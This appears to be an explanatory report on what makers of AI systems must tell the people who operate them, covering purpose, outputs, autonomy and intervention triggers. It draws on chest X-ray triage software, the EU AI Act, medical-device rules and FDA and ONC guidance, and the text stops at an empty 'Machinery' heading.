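# Instructions for operators of AI systems: purpose, outputs, autonomy and when to intervene

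## Who operates an AI system and what instructions are for

Instructions for an AI system are the information its maker supplies so that other people can use the system properly. They can be a printed manual, a help page or a notice inside the product. Most people who run or supervise AI systems did not build them and cannot see how they reach their results, so they depend on the maker for much of what they know about the systems.

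Some hospital tools flag chest X-rays for a possible collapsed lung (pneumothorax). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared one such tool, Milvue's SmartChest, in May 2024. Suppose a radiologist opens her list of X-rays on the first morning her hospital uses it and finds a new label on some of them. What must she know before she starts to read the images?

An operator must first know what the system is for. For example, an FDA summary describes software that analyses frontal chest X-rays of adults for signs of a collapsed lung or of fluid around the lung. It flags suspicious images so that specialists can read them sooner, but it does not diagnose. A system's intended purpose covers the use, users, setting and conditions its maker has in mind. Predictable use outside that purpose is called foreseeable misuse, such as when a night shift stops looking closely at images the software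 hasn't flagged.

The label "SUSPECTED FINDING" is self-explanatory. "NOT PROCESSED" means that the software received something outside its purpose, such as a side view. "CASE PROCESSED" means that the software ran and flagged nothing, but a tired reader could easily take it to mean that the lungs are fine. In testing, the software missed about 7% of collapsed lungs, and the FDA's summary warns against treating an unflagged image as clear.

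She also needs to know the tool's degree of autonomy, which is how much it does without asking anyone. SmartChest has very little autonomy. It puts a flag in the worklist but doesn't alert a doctor or remove any image from the queue, and it leaves the diagnosis to the radiologist.

The last item is intervention triggers, the signs that a human must step in. One is "NOT PROCESSED". Another is a mismatch between the number of images the software received and the number it analysed, both of which appear on the summary image it adds to each study. But the software gives no sign when it misses a collapsed lung. The radiologist has to know that she must read every image, flagged or not, because that is the only protection against this error.

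The most important things for any operator to know are the system's purpose, its outputs, its degree of autonomy and when to intervene. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has a longer list that also includes items such as the provider's contact details and the hardware the system needs.

### Who needs to know what

Milvue is the provider of SmartChest because it develops the system and supplies it under its own name. The hospital is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. The radiologist, who works with the system every day, is the operator. The AI Act defines "provider" and "deployer" in much the same way, but it uses "operator" more broadly. The European Commission's *Article 3* page lists providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors as operators. A radiologist employed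 by the hospital is none of these. The Act also defines instructions for use as information from the provider to the deployer. The instructions are therefore legally addressed to the hospital, and someone there has to pass them on to the radiologist.

That person is only one of several readers. *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks* (Zhou and Danks, 2020) argues that what people need to understand about a system depends on their goals. Engineers, who want to change the system, need to know its inner workings. Users need to know what it does and the conditions under which it performs well, but mostly don't need to know the algorithm. People who are only affected by the system need to know which differences in the input would have changed the result. Dstl's *How much understanding is sufficient?*, a discussion card for British defence projects, divides readers by rank instead. Operators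 get practical knowledge of behaviour, limits and "fail states", while their supervisors get a broader view of performance and risk.

A hospital manager deciding whether to buy the X-ray tool, and for which departments, needs to know that it doesn't reduce the number of images to read, since a specialist must still look at every one. The manager also has to settle who answers for a missed case. The clinician needs to know what the labels mean and which kinds of image the software handles badly. The IT administrator needs neither, but has to connect the software to the hospital's image archive, choose between a local server, where an analysis takes about two seconds, and the cloud, where it takes closer to thirty, and notice when the connection fails. Zhou and Danks's question about inputs suits a person whom a camera has misidentified better than it suits an X-ray patient, who never sees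 the worklist and will more likely want to know whether a doctor still looks at the image and where the image goes afterwards.

There is some survey evidence for such differences. Spagnolli, Tolomini and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in healthcare AI*, asked 812 managers, health professionals, patients and IT workers in Europe how relevant various pieces of information about a medical AI device were. Every group ranked data protection in the top three of 24 items, but health professionals ranked information about which patient types were under-represented in testing second, while IT workers ranked it sixteenth. Training came seventh for health professionals and no higher than sixteenth for any other group. Each person rated only two items, so each average for health professionals rests on about ten ratings. The exact ranks therefore deserve little weight, and some of the disagreement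 between groups is probably noise.

Spagnolli and colleagues count patients among the deployers, but the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use, so it covers neither a patient using a diagnostic app at home nor one being X-rayed. Any information these patients receive must therefore come from something other than what the Act defines as instructions for use.

### How a learned system differs from an ordinary machine

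The manual of an ordinary machine can describe fixed functions. Pressing a given button on an infusion pump delivers a set dose, and if it doesn't, the pump is broken. A system like SmartChest learned its behaviour from examples, 9,560 X-rays from four French institutions, and no specification lists what it will do with the next image. Its provider can only report how often it was right on a set of test images, and it will sometimes be wrong even when it is working as it should.

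An error rate is also harder to use than a function. The 2026 study *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* tested AI software on X-rays of patients lying on their backs. The software found 61% of collapsed lungs overall, but 97.4% of large collapses and 44.9% of small ones. A radiologist who knew only the overall figure would trust the software too little with large collapses and too much with small ones.

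The figures may also not hold at other sites. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* tested a commercial chest X-ray system at several hospitals in two countries and found that results varied from centre to centre. It recommends local testing before routine use and monitoring afterwards. Even if a system's error rates are the same everywhere, the share of its alarms that are correct, called the positive predictive value, is lower where a condition is rare, because more of the images are healthy ones that could trigger a false alarm. A provider cannot state this value without knowing how common the condition is among the deployer's patients.

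A software update can correct many old errors and still introduce a few new ones, perhaps on the very kind of image for which the radiologist had come to rely on the system. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) treats keeping an updated system compatible with its users' expectations as a design problem in its own right. If the provider cannot do this, the instructions have to describe how the system's behaviour has changed, and a new version number is not enough.

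The worst failures for someone writing instructions are silent ones, errors that the system does not signal and that look like normal output. In a well-known example, *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) examined chest X-rays in which most patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat it. The software did far worse on patients without a drain, who were untreated and most needed to be flagged, but the overall score hid the problem. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses the same link between drains and collapsed lungs to test a remedy. The FDA's summary of SmartChest gives no sign that it shares this flaw, but it also gives no separate figures for patients with and without drains.

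### What people do with a system's advice

Whether this information helps depends on how the operator interprets it. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, had terms for this long before today's AI.

A mental model is a person's working idea of what a system can do and when it will fail. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* represents the simplest form as a function *m* that labels each input "true" if the person trusts the system to get it right and "false" otherwise. Real mental models are less complete because people build them from limited experience. They also go wrong in predictable ways. Participants in the experiment behind *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) tended to overestimate AI systems relative to themselves. They also expected a system that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence to the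 contrary. A radiologist who watches the tool catch a faint trace of fluid may likewise assume it can detect small lung collapses. Instructions can correct that assumption before it harms a patient.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without looking for evidence against it. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* divides the resulting errors into commission, following wrong advice, and omission, failing to act because the system flagged nothing. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from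 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The AI was a sham and its errors were frequent, so a hospital cannot use these figures to predict how often its own staff will be misled, but they make it hard to believe that expertise alone is enough protection.

Over-reliance is the broader pattern of accepting outputs that are wrong. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called it "misuse", a narrower sense of the word than the AI Act's. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that even a highly motivated person can keep watching a display for only about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. The supervisor of a system that runs by itself for hours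 faces this problem, while a radiologist who reads each image does not.

Under-reliance, or "disuse", is rejecting outputs that are right. Parasuraman and Riley trace it mostly to false alarms, which become more common when designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the condition is. After many false alarms, people stop responding. Warnings meant to reduce over-reliance can therefore make under-reliance worse, and a manual that consists only of warnings may have this effect. Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. They mean trust that matches what the system can do and changes with its performance across functions and situations. Instructions that follow this advice would tell the radiologist both where the tool performs well and where it performs poorly.

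### Instructions among other measures

Instructions are one of several overlapping ways to influence what an operator does. Interface design determines what the operator sees and can do while using the system, and it can also deliver instructions. SmartChest's summary image, for example, carries a notice that the product is for prioritisation only. Training adds practice. Bainbridge doubted that people understand or remember much of what they learn about a process in a classroom if they never apply it, and the same doubt applies to a manual that someone reads once. Safeguards work whether or not the operator has read the instructions. Because SmartChest leaves unflagged images in the queue, a radiologist who has never opened the manual will still come across them.

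Safety engineers first try to remove a hazard by changing the design, then add guards against what remains, and only then warn people about the rest. Article 9 of the AI Act follows the same order for high-risk systems, with information and training last. For the chest-drain problem, the provider would first retrain the software to recognise a collapsed lung when no drain is present. The guard would be a rule built into the worklist that every image reaches a human reader. A warning about untreated patients would come third. Design changes come first because they protect patients on every shift, while a warning works only if somebody has read it, remembers it and has time to act on it.

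With learned systems, though, warnings still have to cover a good deal, because retraining cannot remove every error and nobody has a complete list of those that remain. Design can at least make them easier to notice. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", and Lee and See suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes serve better than a more capable one that its users cannot understand.

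Instructions have to fit the work as people actually do it. *Defining the operating environment*, a University of York guide for developers of clinical AI, contrasts this with work as designers imagine it, and asks developers to cover emergencies and maintenance as well as routine work. Instructions will still miss some events. Bainbridge thought it inadequate to expect operators to handle unfamiliar events by consulting procedures alone, and found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on those people to provide intelligence. A list of intervention triggers will also miss some cases, so operators also need to understand the system's purpose and limits well enough to recognise them.

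## What the EU AI Act requires instructions to say

The EU AI Act lists what instructions for use must contain, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include products, and safety components of products, that an outside body must assess under the EU product laws listed in Annex I. Those laws include medical-device law, so software like SmartChest can be high-risk. Annex III adds certain uses, such as recruitment, education, migration management and biometric identification. The rules on instructions will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

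### Article 13, item by item

Article 13 lists what instructions must contain. The July 2026 text, on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires instructions to be concise, complete, correct, clear and understandable to deployers. Providers will often have to choose between completeness and concision, and the Article gives no rule for that choice.

Suppose a company sells hospitals software that reads applications for nursing jobs, scores each applicant and proposes a shortlist to a recruiter. The table goes through Article 13(3) using this invented example.

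| Item | What the instructions must give | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The provider's identity and contact details | An address for reporting that every graduate of one nursing school scored zero |
| (b)(i) | The intended purpose | Ranking applications for nursing posts, for a recruiter who reads the shortlist |
| (b)(ii) | Tested and expected accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and circumstances that may affect them | How often the software and experienced recruiters chose the same applicants in tests, with a note that scanned CVs lower the figure |
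| (b)(iii) | Circumstances that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in intended use or foreseeable misuse | Good applicants lose their chance if the recruiter never opens applications below the shortlist |
| (b)(iv) | Features that help to explain an output, where applicable | The software highlights the lines of a CV that raised or lowered the score |
| (b)(v) | Performance for particular people or groups, when appropriate | Separate accuracy figures for nurses who trained abroad |
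| (b)(vi) | Requirements for input data, or relevant facts about the training and test data, when appropriate | The software accepts PDF files in English and French |
| (b)(vii) | Help with interpreting and using the output, where applicable | A score of 80 measures the match with the job description and is not an 80% chance of doing the job well |
| (c) | Changes that the provider had already planned at the initial conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements | Support for CVs in Polish next year, with the expected effect on accuracy |
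| (d) | Human oversight measures | The recruiter can reorder the shortlist and must approve it before anyone receives an invitation |
| (e) | Computing needs, expected lifetime, maintenance and updates | A monthly update of the list of recognised nursing qualifications |
| (f) | How to collect, store and interpret logs, where relevant | Where to find the record of each score and of each change a recruiter made |

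The definition of foreseeable misuse on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* page covers predictable interaction with other systems as well as human behaviour. If a hospital's calendar software automatically invites everyone on the shortlist, the recruiter no longer decides whom to invite, even though nobody intended that. A provider that can foresee such a link should warn about it.

Several items demand more than they seem to. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, break Articles 9 to 15 and the Act's list of technical documentation into 94 checklist items and 488 questions for providers of recruitment software. They developed this toolkit with staff of an Italian bank and have yet to evaluate it in user studies. One question is whether the instructions help with applicants whose scores are nearly identical. A recruiter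 who sees 81 and 79 will probably take the ranking seriously even if the difference is noise. Another is what the recruiter should do with a CV from someone outside the groups on which the provider tested the software. Accuracy figures alone don't answer that, so the recruiter needs to be told what to do, such as reading the CV without looking at the score.

The qualifiers "where applicable" and "when appropriate" weaken the list. They apply to explanation features, group performance, input data and help with interpreting the output, which are among the things an operator most needs. The provider is the first to judge whether each item is required. Under the toolkit, the provider must justify omissions. For group performance, the toolkit also includes a question on whether the instructions mention the omission. A mention would at least let a hospital ask why the information is missing.

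### Sales material and the intended purpose

Much of the list depends on the system's intended purpose, because the provider has to report accuracy and risks for that purpose. The Act defines this purpose as the use, context and conditions that the provider specifies in the instructions for use, promotional and sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Careful instructions are therefore not enough if the provider promises more in its sales materials.

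The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this to decide which systems are high-risk. Suppose a company sells a general writing assistant and rules out recruitment in its terms of service, but its website shows a manager using it to rank CVs. Under the draft, the assistant counts as high-risk despite the exclusion. A system can also count as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Its purpose then includes those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. The draft is not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but this reading follows closely from the definition.

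Sales claims also affect what counts as misuse. If the brochure for the nursing software promises that it will replace first-round screening, a hospital that rejects everyone below the shortlist without reading their applications can argue that it is using the software as intended, even if the manual says to read every application.

A deployer can also change a system's purpose. An employer that starts using a system outside the high-risk class to rank applicants becomes a provider under Article 25, and so has to write the instructions itself. It may know little about how the system fails. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, obliges the original provider to help, including by passing on known limitations and failure modes. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody should turn the system into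 a high-risk one.

### Autonomy and oversight

Article 13's list covers autonomy and when to intervene only indirectly, through item (d), which refers to the oversight measures in Article 14. Article 14, which Punzi and colleagues paraphrase closely, requires these measures to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build a measure into the system or identify one for the deployer to carry out.

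Software that only sorts applications needs little oversight beyond a recruiter who reads them. If it also sent rejection letters overnight, it would need a stronger oversight measure. The provider might build in a delay so that a recruiter can check the letters in the morning, or instruct the hospital to approve each batch. The instructions have to describe whichever measure is used, and a reader can usually infer from it how much the software does on its own.

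The Act is less clear about whether the provider must state this directly. It defines AI systems as having "varying levels of autonomy" but gives no scale. Still, item (b) requires the instructions to describe the system's characteristics and capabilities, and the seven parts it lists are only a minimum. Sending letters without approval is plainly a characteristic of the software, so instructions that left it out would be hard to defend as complete.

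Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its capabilities and limits, monitor it well enough to detect anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret the output correctly. They must be free to decide not to use the system in any particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They also need a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. All these requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can argue for less where the risks are small.

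### Does the Act require intervention triggers?

A person who can stop a system may not know when to stop it, so an intervention trigger specifies the conditions for doing so. For the nursing software, the trigger could be a shortlist with no graduates of a school that normally supplies a fifth of the names.

The argument that instructions must state such triggers depends on reading several provisions together. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, calls for mechanisms that help overseers decide "if, when and how to intervene". Article 13 requires enough transparency for deployers to meet their own obligations, which include monitoring the system on the basis of the instructions. A hospital can hardly do that if the instructions don't specify what to watch for. The provider must already describe circumstances that lower accuracy or create risks, and these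 make up most of the material for a list of triggers.

The wording of the articles, however, suggests that providers don't have to explain when to intervene. A recital helps to interpret the law but does not create a duty. Article 14 covers what overseers are able to do, and a stop button meets the provision on stopping even if nobody has explained when to press it. Operators may also be unable to recognize the circumstances that a provider has to describe. For example, "Accuracy is lower for applicants with unusual careers" would be a proper statement under item (b)(ii), but a recruiter can't act on it without knowing which careers count as unusual and what to do about them.

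The Act requires providers to give overseers enough information to judge when to intervene. It probably does not require a list of triggers, though a list is the most direct way to provide that information. Instructions that only told the recruiter "you may override any score at any time" would be weak on this reading, but it is unclear whether they would be unlawful. The rules do not apply yet, so no authority has had to enforce them.

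Punzi and colleagues ask the provider to work out in which situations it would be right not to use the system or to override it, how overseers learn that such a situation has arisen, and whether the system suspends itself when uncertainty passes a set threshold. A provider that answered these questions would have a good list of triggers for intervention. But the toolkit's purpose is to collect evidence of compliance, so the answers could be filed without ever being shown to recruiters.

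### What deployers must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties, which give the instructions legal force. A deployer must take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to the instructions. If the provider of the nursing software writes that a recruiter must read every application from abroad, the hospital has to arrange for that. A line such as "use with care" doesn't specify anything for the hospital to arrange.

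This gives providers a reason to write demanding precautions, because the hospital then has to carry them out. As a sensible check against this, the toolkit includes questions about whether measures left to the deployer are feasible, and whether the provider has verified with deployers that they can act on its guidance when accuracy drops.

The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. Authority matters as much as training, because a junior recruiter who recognises a bad shortlist cannot oversee the system without the power to hold back the invitations. The Act's general duty on AI literacy is weaker. Since the 2026 amendment, providers and deployers of any AI system have to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee a particular level.

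If the hospital controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. It must normally keep any of the system's logs that it controls for at least six months.

Article 26 also sets triggers for intervention, but they concern the whole system rather than single outputs. If the hospital has reason to think that using the system according to the instructions may create a risk of the kind the Act covers, it must suspend the system. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the rules, without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The suspension rule covers cases in which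 the instructions themselves are inadequate, so following them does not entitle a deployer to keep using the system.

### The Spanish guide

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), published a non-binding guide to Article 13 in December 2025, but much of it only restates the law. The chapter on requirements quotes each item, paraphrases it briefly and points to a list of general measures. For item (d), it says that people can oversee a system only if it is transparent, then recommends nearly everything else in the guide, plus the measures in a separate guide to Article 14. A provider would learn little from this about what to write.

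The guide's examples are more useful. One is a system that awards financial aid to families at risk of social exclusion. Its conditions of use should set out the criteria, such as income over a given period, the number and ages of family members, recurring costs like a mortgage, and any dependent or disabled relatives. A family that receives no aid should learn why, and under what conditions it would qualify. The system learned from data on past decades, when most families were traditional. AESIA therefore wants the conditions of use to cover equal treatment of single-parent and other newer kinds of family, and wants monitoring to confirm that these families are treated equally.

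AESIA's other example is an insulin pump that calculates and delivers doses. An alarm alerts a doctor that a patient's next dose is unusual, although the blood values resemble earlier ones. The doctor contacts the provider, decides what to do about the dose and asks the patient about anything the pump could not take into account. This is a complete intervention trigger because it includes both an observable condition and a response. The benefits system example is less complete. Officials notice that the proposed aid for one family is out of line with what similar families received, and they open a request with the provider, but the guide does not mention whether they should hold back the decision in the meantime.

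AESIA also recommends minimum values for performance metrics, below which the system needs to be retrained or even stopped. That is a good idea for monitoring a system over months, but the guide gives no such value for either example. More disappointingly, its suggested outline for the instructions has no place for human oversight, although it has places for contact details, purpose, recommended and unsuitable uses, performance, biases, attacks, data, logs and updates. A provider that copied the outline would leave out item (d), which is the natural place for intervention triggers.

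AESIA advises choosing the simplest model that does the job, so that its outputs are easier to explain. For both examples, it picks decision trees and linear regression and rules out neural networks, whose inner workings are hard to follow. A provider that builds on another company's language model is already using a neural network, so it no longer has that choice.

### Building on another company's model

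Punzi and colleagues consider a recruitment system that uses another company's general-purpose model to read CVs, score applicants and produce a shortlist. The firm that sells the system is legally responsible for its instructions, but it depends on the model's supplier for some of the information it would need to write them.

The supplier must give such firms general information about the model, how it developed the model and where the data came from. Only national authorities and the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models, are entitled to the fuller documentation, which details the training process and the reasons for key design choices. Trade secrets can restrict disclosure further. The EU's Code of Practice for these models includes a standard documentation form, but the Code is voluntary and largely divides the information between firms and authorities in the same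 way.

As a result, the recruitment firm may be unable to tell an employer why the system prefers certain CVs. It can remove a line from a CV and see how the score changes, but it cannot examine the calculations inside a closed model. If it asks the model to explain a score, the explanation may be unreliable, a risk that the toolkit tells providers to address. The supplier may also update the model at a time the firm does not control. The firm then cannot announce the change in advance under item (c), and the accuracy figures in its instructions may no longer hold.

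The gap is much smaller for accuracy than for explanation. The firm can run its whole system on test applications and measure how often it goes wrong, overall and for particular groups, without knowing anything about the model's training. Missing information from the supplier is therefore a poor excuse for leaving out error rates.

The 2026 regulation improves the firm's position somewhat. Article 25 requires a written agreement between provider and supplier on the information and technical access that the provider needs. The amended version names suppliers of AI models, and breaches can now lead to fines. The Act also encourages the AI Office to draw up voluntary model terms for these agreements, but Punzi and colleagues report that it has not yet published any. A small firm negotiating with a large model developer would probably benefit from them.

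### The postponement and the missing guidance

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III and a year later for Annex I. The European Union postponed them because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 26, but the Commission may limit some requirements for products such as medical devices where the laws covering those products protect people at least as well.

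The rules will apply later to many systems, because a system already on the market on the start date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model was on sale by then. A private employer could therefore buy recruitment software in 2030 without Article 13 instructions if the software first went on sale in early 2027 and its design has not changed significantly since. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

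The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, the consultation on the draft ran until 23 July and the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. That version does not seem to have appeared by early December. The amended Act also provides for guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which would cover instructions, oversight and the deployer's duties, but it sets no general deadline for them.

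European standards will supply more of the technical detail. Once the EU lists a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. The relevant draft for instructions is prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. In December 2025, AESIA described it as still under development. Any clear answer for providers on intervention triggers before the rules apply will have to come from this standard or the Commission's remaining guidelines.

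## What rules for medical devices, machinery and cars require

Medical devices, machinery and cars have their own rules on what users must be told. For example, medical-device law already governs the instructions a hospital gets when it buys X-ray software, although Article 13 of the AI Act will not apply to such products until 2028.

### Medical devices in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires the information supplied with a device to state its intended purpose, the conditions it is for, the intended patients and users, and any contraindications (circumstances in which it should not be used). The wording must suit the users' knowledge and training. The Regulation also bans names, pictures and advertising that could mislead people about what a device is for or how well it works.

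The chapter has less on outputs. It requires information on the device's performance characteristics and the claimed accuracy of any measurements it makes. No item specifically covers what a label like SmartChest's "CASE PROCESSED" means, although the general duty to supply relevant safety information should cover it. The chapter has no separate item on autonomy either.

The instructions must explain what to do if the device malfunctions or its performance changes in a way that may affect safety. This requirement suits an infusion pump better than X-ray software, which misses some collapsed lungs even when it works as designed. The manufacturer must still disclose such a risk as a limitation, precaution or warning. "The software may miss small collapses" would probably be enough to comply, even though it doesn't tell the radiologist what to do about them.

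Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that national authorities designate to assess products. The notified body assesses a file that includes the instructions. For most devices in the middle risk classes, though, it examines the files of only a representative sample, so it may never read a particular product's instructions. For most devices in the lowest class, nobody outside the company checks the instructions before sale.

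### Testing whether users can follow instructions

An accurate manual can still confuse its readers. IEC 62366-1, an international standard for medical device usability, sets out a process for checking for this before a device is sold. It treats the manual and any training as parts of the user interface, along with the screen and buttons.

The manufacturer first describes the users, the patients and the place of use. It then looks for tasks in which a mistake could cause harm and writes a scenario for each. In a scenario for X-ray software, a radiologist on a night shift might see "CASE PROCESSED" and only glance at the image. During design, the manufacturer runs small tests to find problems with draft screens and manuals. When the product is finished, people like the intended users work through the most important scenarios with it, while observers record their mistakes and then ask what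 caused them.

If the manufacturer relies on a warning to control a risk, it must show that users can notice the warning, understand it and act correctly on it. The standard excludes abnormal use, such as knowingly disregarding a warning. A tired radiologist who skims an unflagged image is probably not knowingly disregarding a warning, so the manufacturer should count the skimming as a use error and test for it.

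These tests are small. The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If one radiologist in ten misreads a label, the chance that at least one of 15 participants misreads it is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%, but it falls to about 26% if one in fifty does. A test of this size is good at finding common misunderstandings but can't show how common they are. It is also poor at detecting over-reliance, because over-reliance may take weeks of correct outputs to develop and participants who know they are being watched will probably read every image carefully.

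As a partial remedy, the FDA's newer draft guidance on AI suggests that manufacturers of more complex devices could run a small clinical study that records how users interpreted the outputs and what they did next. The draft lets manufacturers choose whether to use a usability evaluation as evidence that they have controlled risks from misunderstood information. If they do, the evaluation should show that users can find the information and apply it.

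### The FDA's labelling advice

US law requires a prescription device's labelling, which includes its manual, to let a licensed practitioner use the device safely and for its intended purpose. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) sets out what this could mean for AI. It is still a draft, and even the final version will be a recommendation. According to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. An FDA agenda from the year before had it on the second-priority list.

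The draft is more specific than the European chapter. It says the labelling should explain what the output means and how to use it, and it has a separate heading for the intended degree of automation. The labelling should also report performance in important subgroups, with confidence intervals, and list all known limitations. If a hospital can choose between settings that trade missed cases against false alarms, the labelling should tell users how to see which setting is active. Otherwise, a radiologist would not know how far to trust an unflagged image.

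The FDA has no heading for when to intervene. Its advice on limitations comes closest. For example, if the training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, the manufacturer could disclose this in the labelling, so that users are aware of it when the software suggests that form as a diagnosis. The manufacturer could easily turn this into an instruction on when to intervene by adding what the doctor should do, such as order a second test.

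The draft includes a model card, a short standard summary of an AI model, for invented software that screens electrocardiograms for "Disease X". The software has three outputs. The first reports the disease and advises further evaluation. The second reports that the disease is unlikely, with an instruction to use clinical judgement. The third is an error message for recordings that fail a quality check. Each output gives the doctor an instruction or identifies a problem, which makes it better than a message such as "CASE PROCESSED".

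The card gives a sensitivity of 87%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 56%, but the last figure depends on how common the disease is. It fits a group in which 20% of patients are ill, as in the example's data. Among 1,000 such patients, the software would correctly flag 174 of the 200 who are ill and wrongly flag 136 of the 800 who are not, so 56% of flagged patients would have the disease. In a clinic where only 2% have the disease, it would correctly flag about 17 patients in 1,000 and wrongly flag about 167, so only about 9% of flagged patients would have it. A doctor there who relied on the 56% figure would greatly overestimate the chance that a flagged patient is ill. The card would be more useful if it gave the predictive value for several rates of disease.

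The example also shows that a limit given in one part of a document can be missing from another. The study that tested the software excluded patients with pacemakers, but the indications for use don't mention them. A doctor who read only the indications might use the software on such a patient.

Manufacturers send the proposed labelling to the FDA as part of their application to sell a device. This is a stronger check than sampling, but many low-risk devices are exempt from review, and some software that supports clinicians' decisions does not legally count as a device.

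Software built on generative AI is harder to describe in advance because it accepts open-ended questions. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on such devices, which does not commit the agency to any policy. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's paper would grade risk on two scales, one for how far the device acts by itself, from giving information to acting with full autonomy, and one for how much harm a wrong output could do. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency also asks whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes an output for patients any less directive. The agency is right to ask, because a patient told by a chatbot to stop taking a drug may well stop before seeing any doctor.

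### The rise and fall of source attributes

Hospitals also use predictive tools inside their electronic record systems, such as software that warns of sepsis. In late 2023 the US Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) finalised a rule on what vendors of certified record systems had to disclose about these tools. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) counts 31 required "source attributes" and calls the rule the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in such systems. Vendors had a strong reason to comply, because hospitals and doctors need certified systems to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments.

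The text of the rule, in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), is unusually clear about purpose and autonomy. Vendors had to name the intended use, patients and users, and state whether the output was a prediction, a classification, a recommendation or something else. They also had to describe the tool's intended role in decisions, for example whether it "informs, augments, replaces clinical management". This scale is crude, but a nurse would learn from it whether she is expected to decide for herself. Vendors also had to list known risks and the tasks, situations or populations for which they cautioned against using the tool. They did not have to list signs that an individual prediction was wrong.

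The rule had two weak points. First, a vendor could mark several attributes as unavailable, including the results of testing on data from elsewhere and evidence that the tool improved patients' health. These are among the first things a careful hospital would want to know. Second, the system had to show the attributes only to "a limited set of identified users". A hospital could extend access to all its clinicians, but ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) advised clinicians to ask their leadership and vendors to "show me the source attributes!", which suggests that they did not routinely see this information in their daily work.

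ONC has now dropped the duty. It proposed the change at the end of 2025 and published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that the rule takes effect on 28 December and removes the source attributes and the vendors' duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. ONC kept many of the other requirements it had proposed to cut.

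ONC relied partly on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. Those reports may well be accurate, but they are a weak reason for removing the duty. Developers bear the cost of disclosure, so they have an interest in reporting low use. Low use may also reflect where the information was and who could open it. And a purchasing committee that reads the information once, before the hospital switches a tool on, can protect patients even if no nurse ever reads it.

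The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirements unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The California Attorney General compared the attributes to a nutrition label in a 2026 letter. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospitals and clinicians objected to having to vet AI tools themselves, and that ONC may return to the subject in a later rule. Until then, a hospital will mostly have to ask for the information in its contract with the vendor. A large hospital network can probably insist on it, but a small rural hospital may not be able to.

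HTI-5 also weakens the rules on usability testing. Vendors of record systems will no longer have to test certain functions with users and report the results. They will only have to attest that they meet the requirement for safety-enhanced design.

### Machinery

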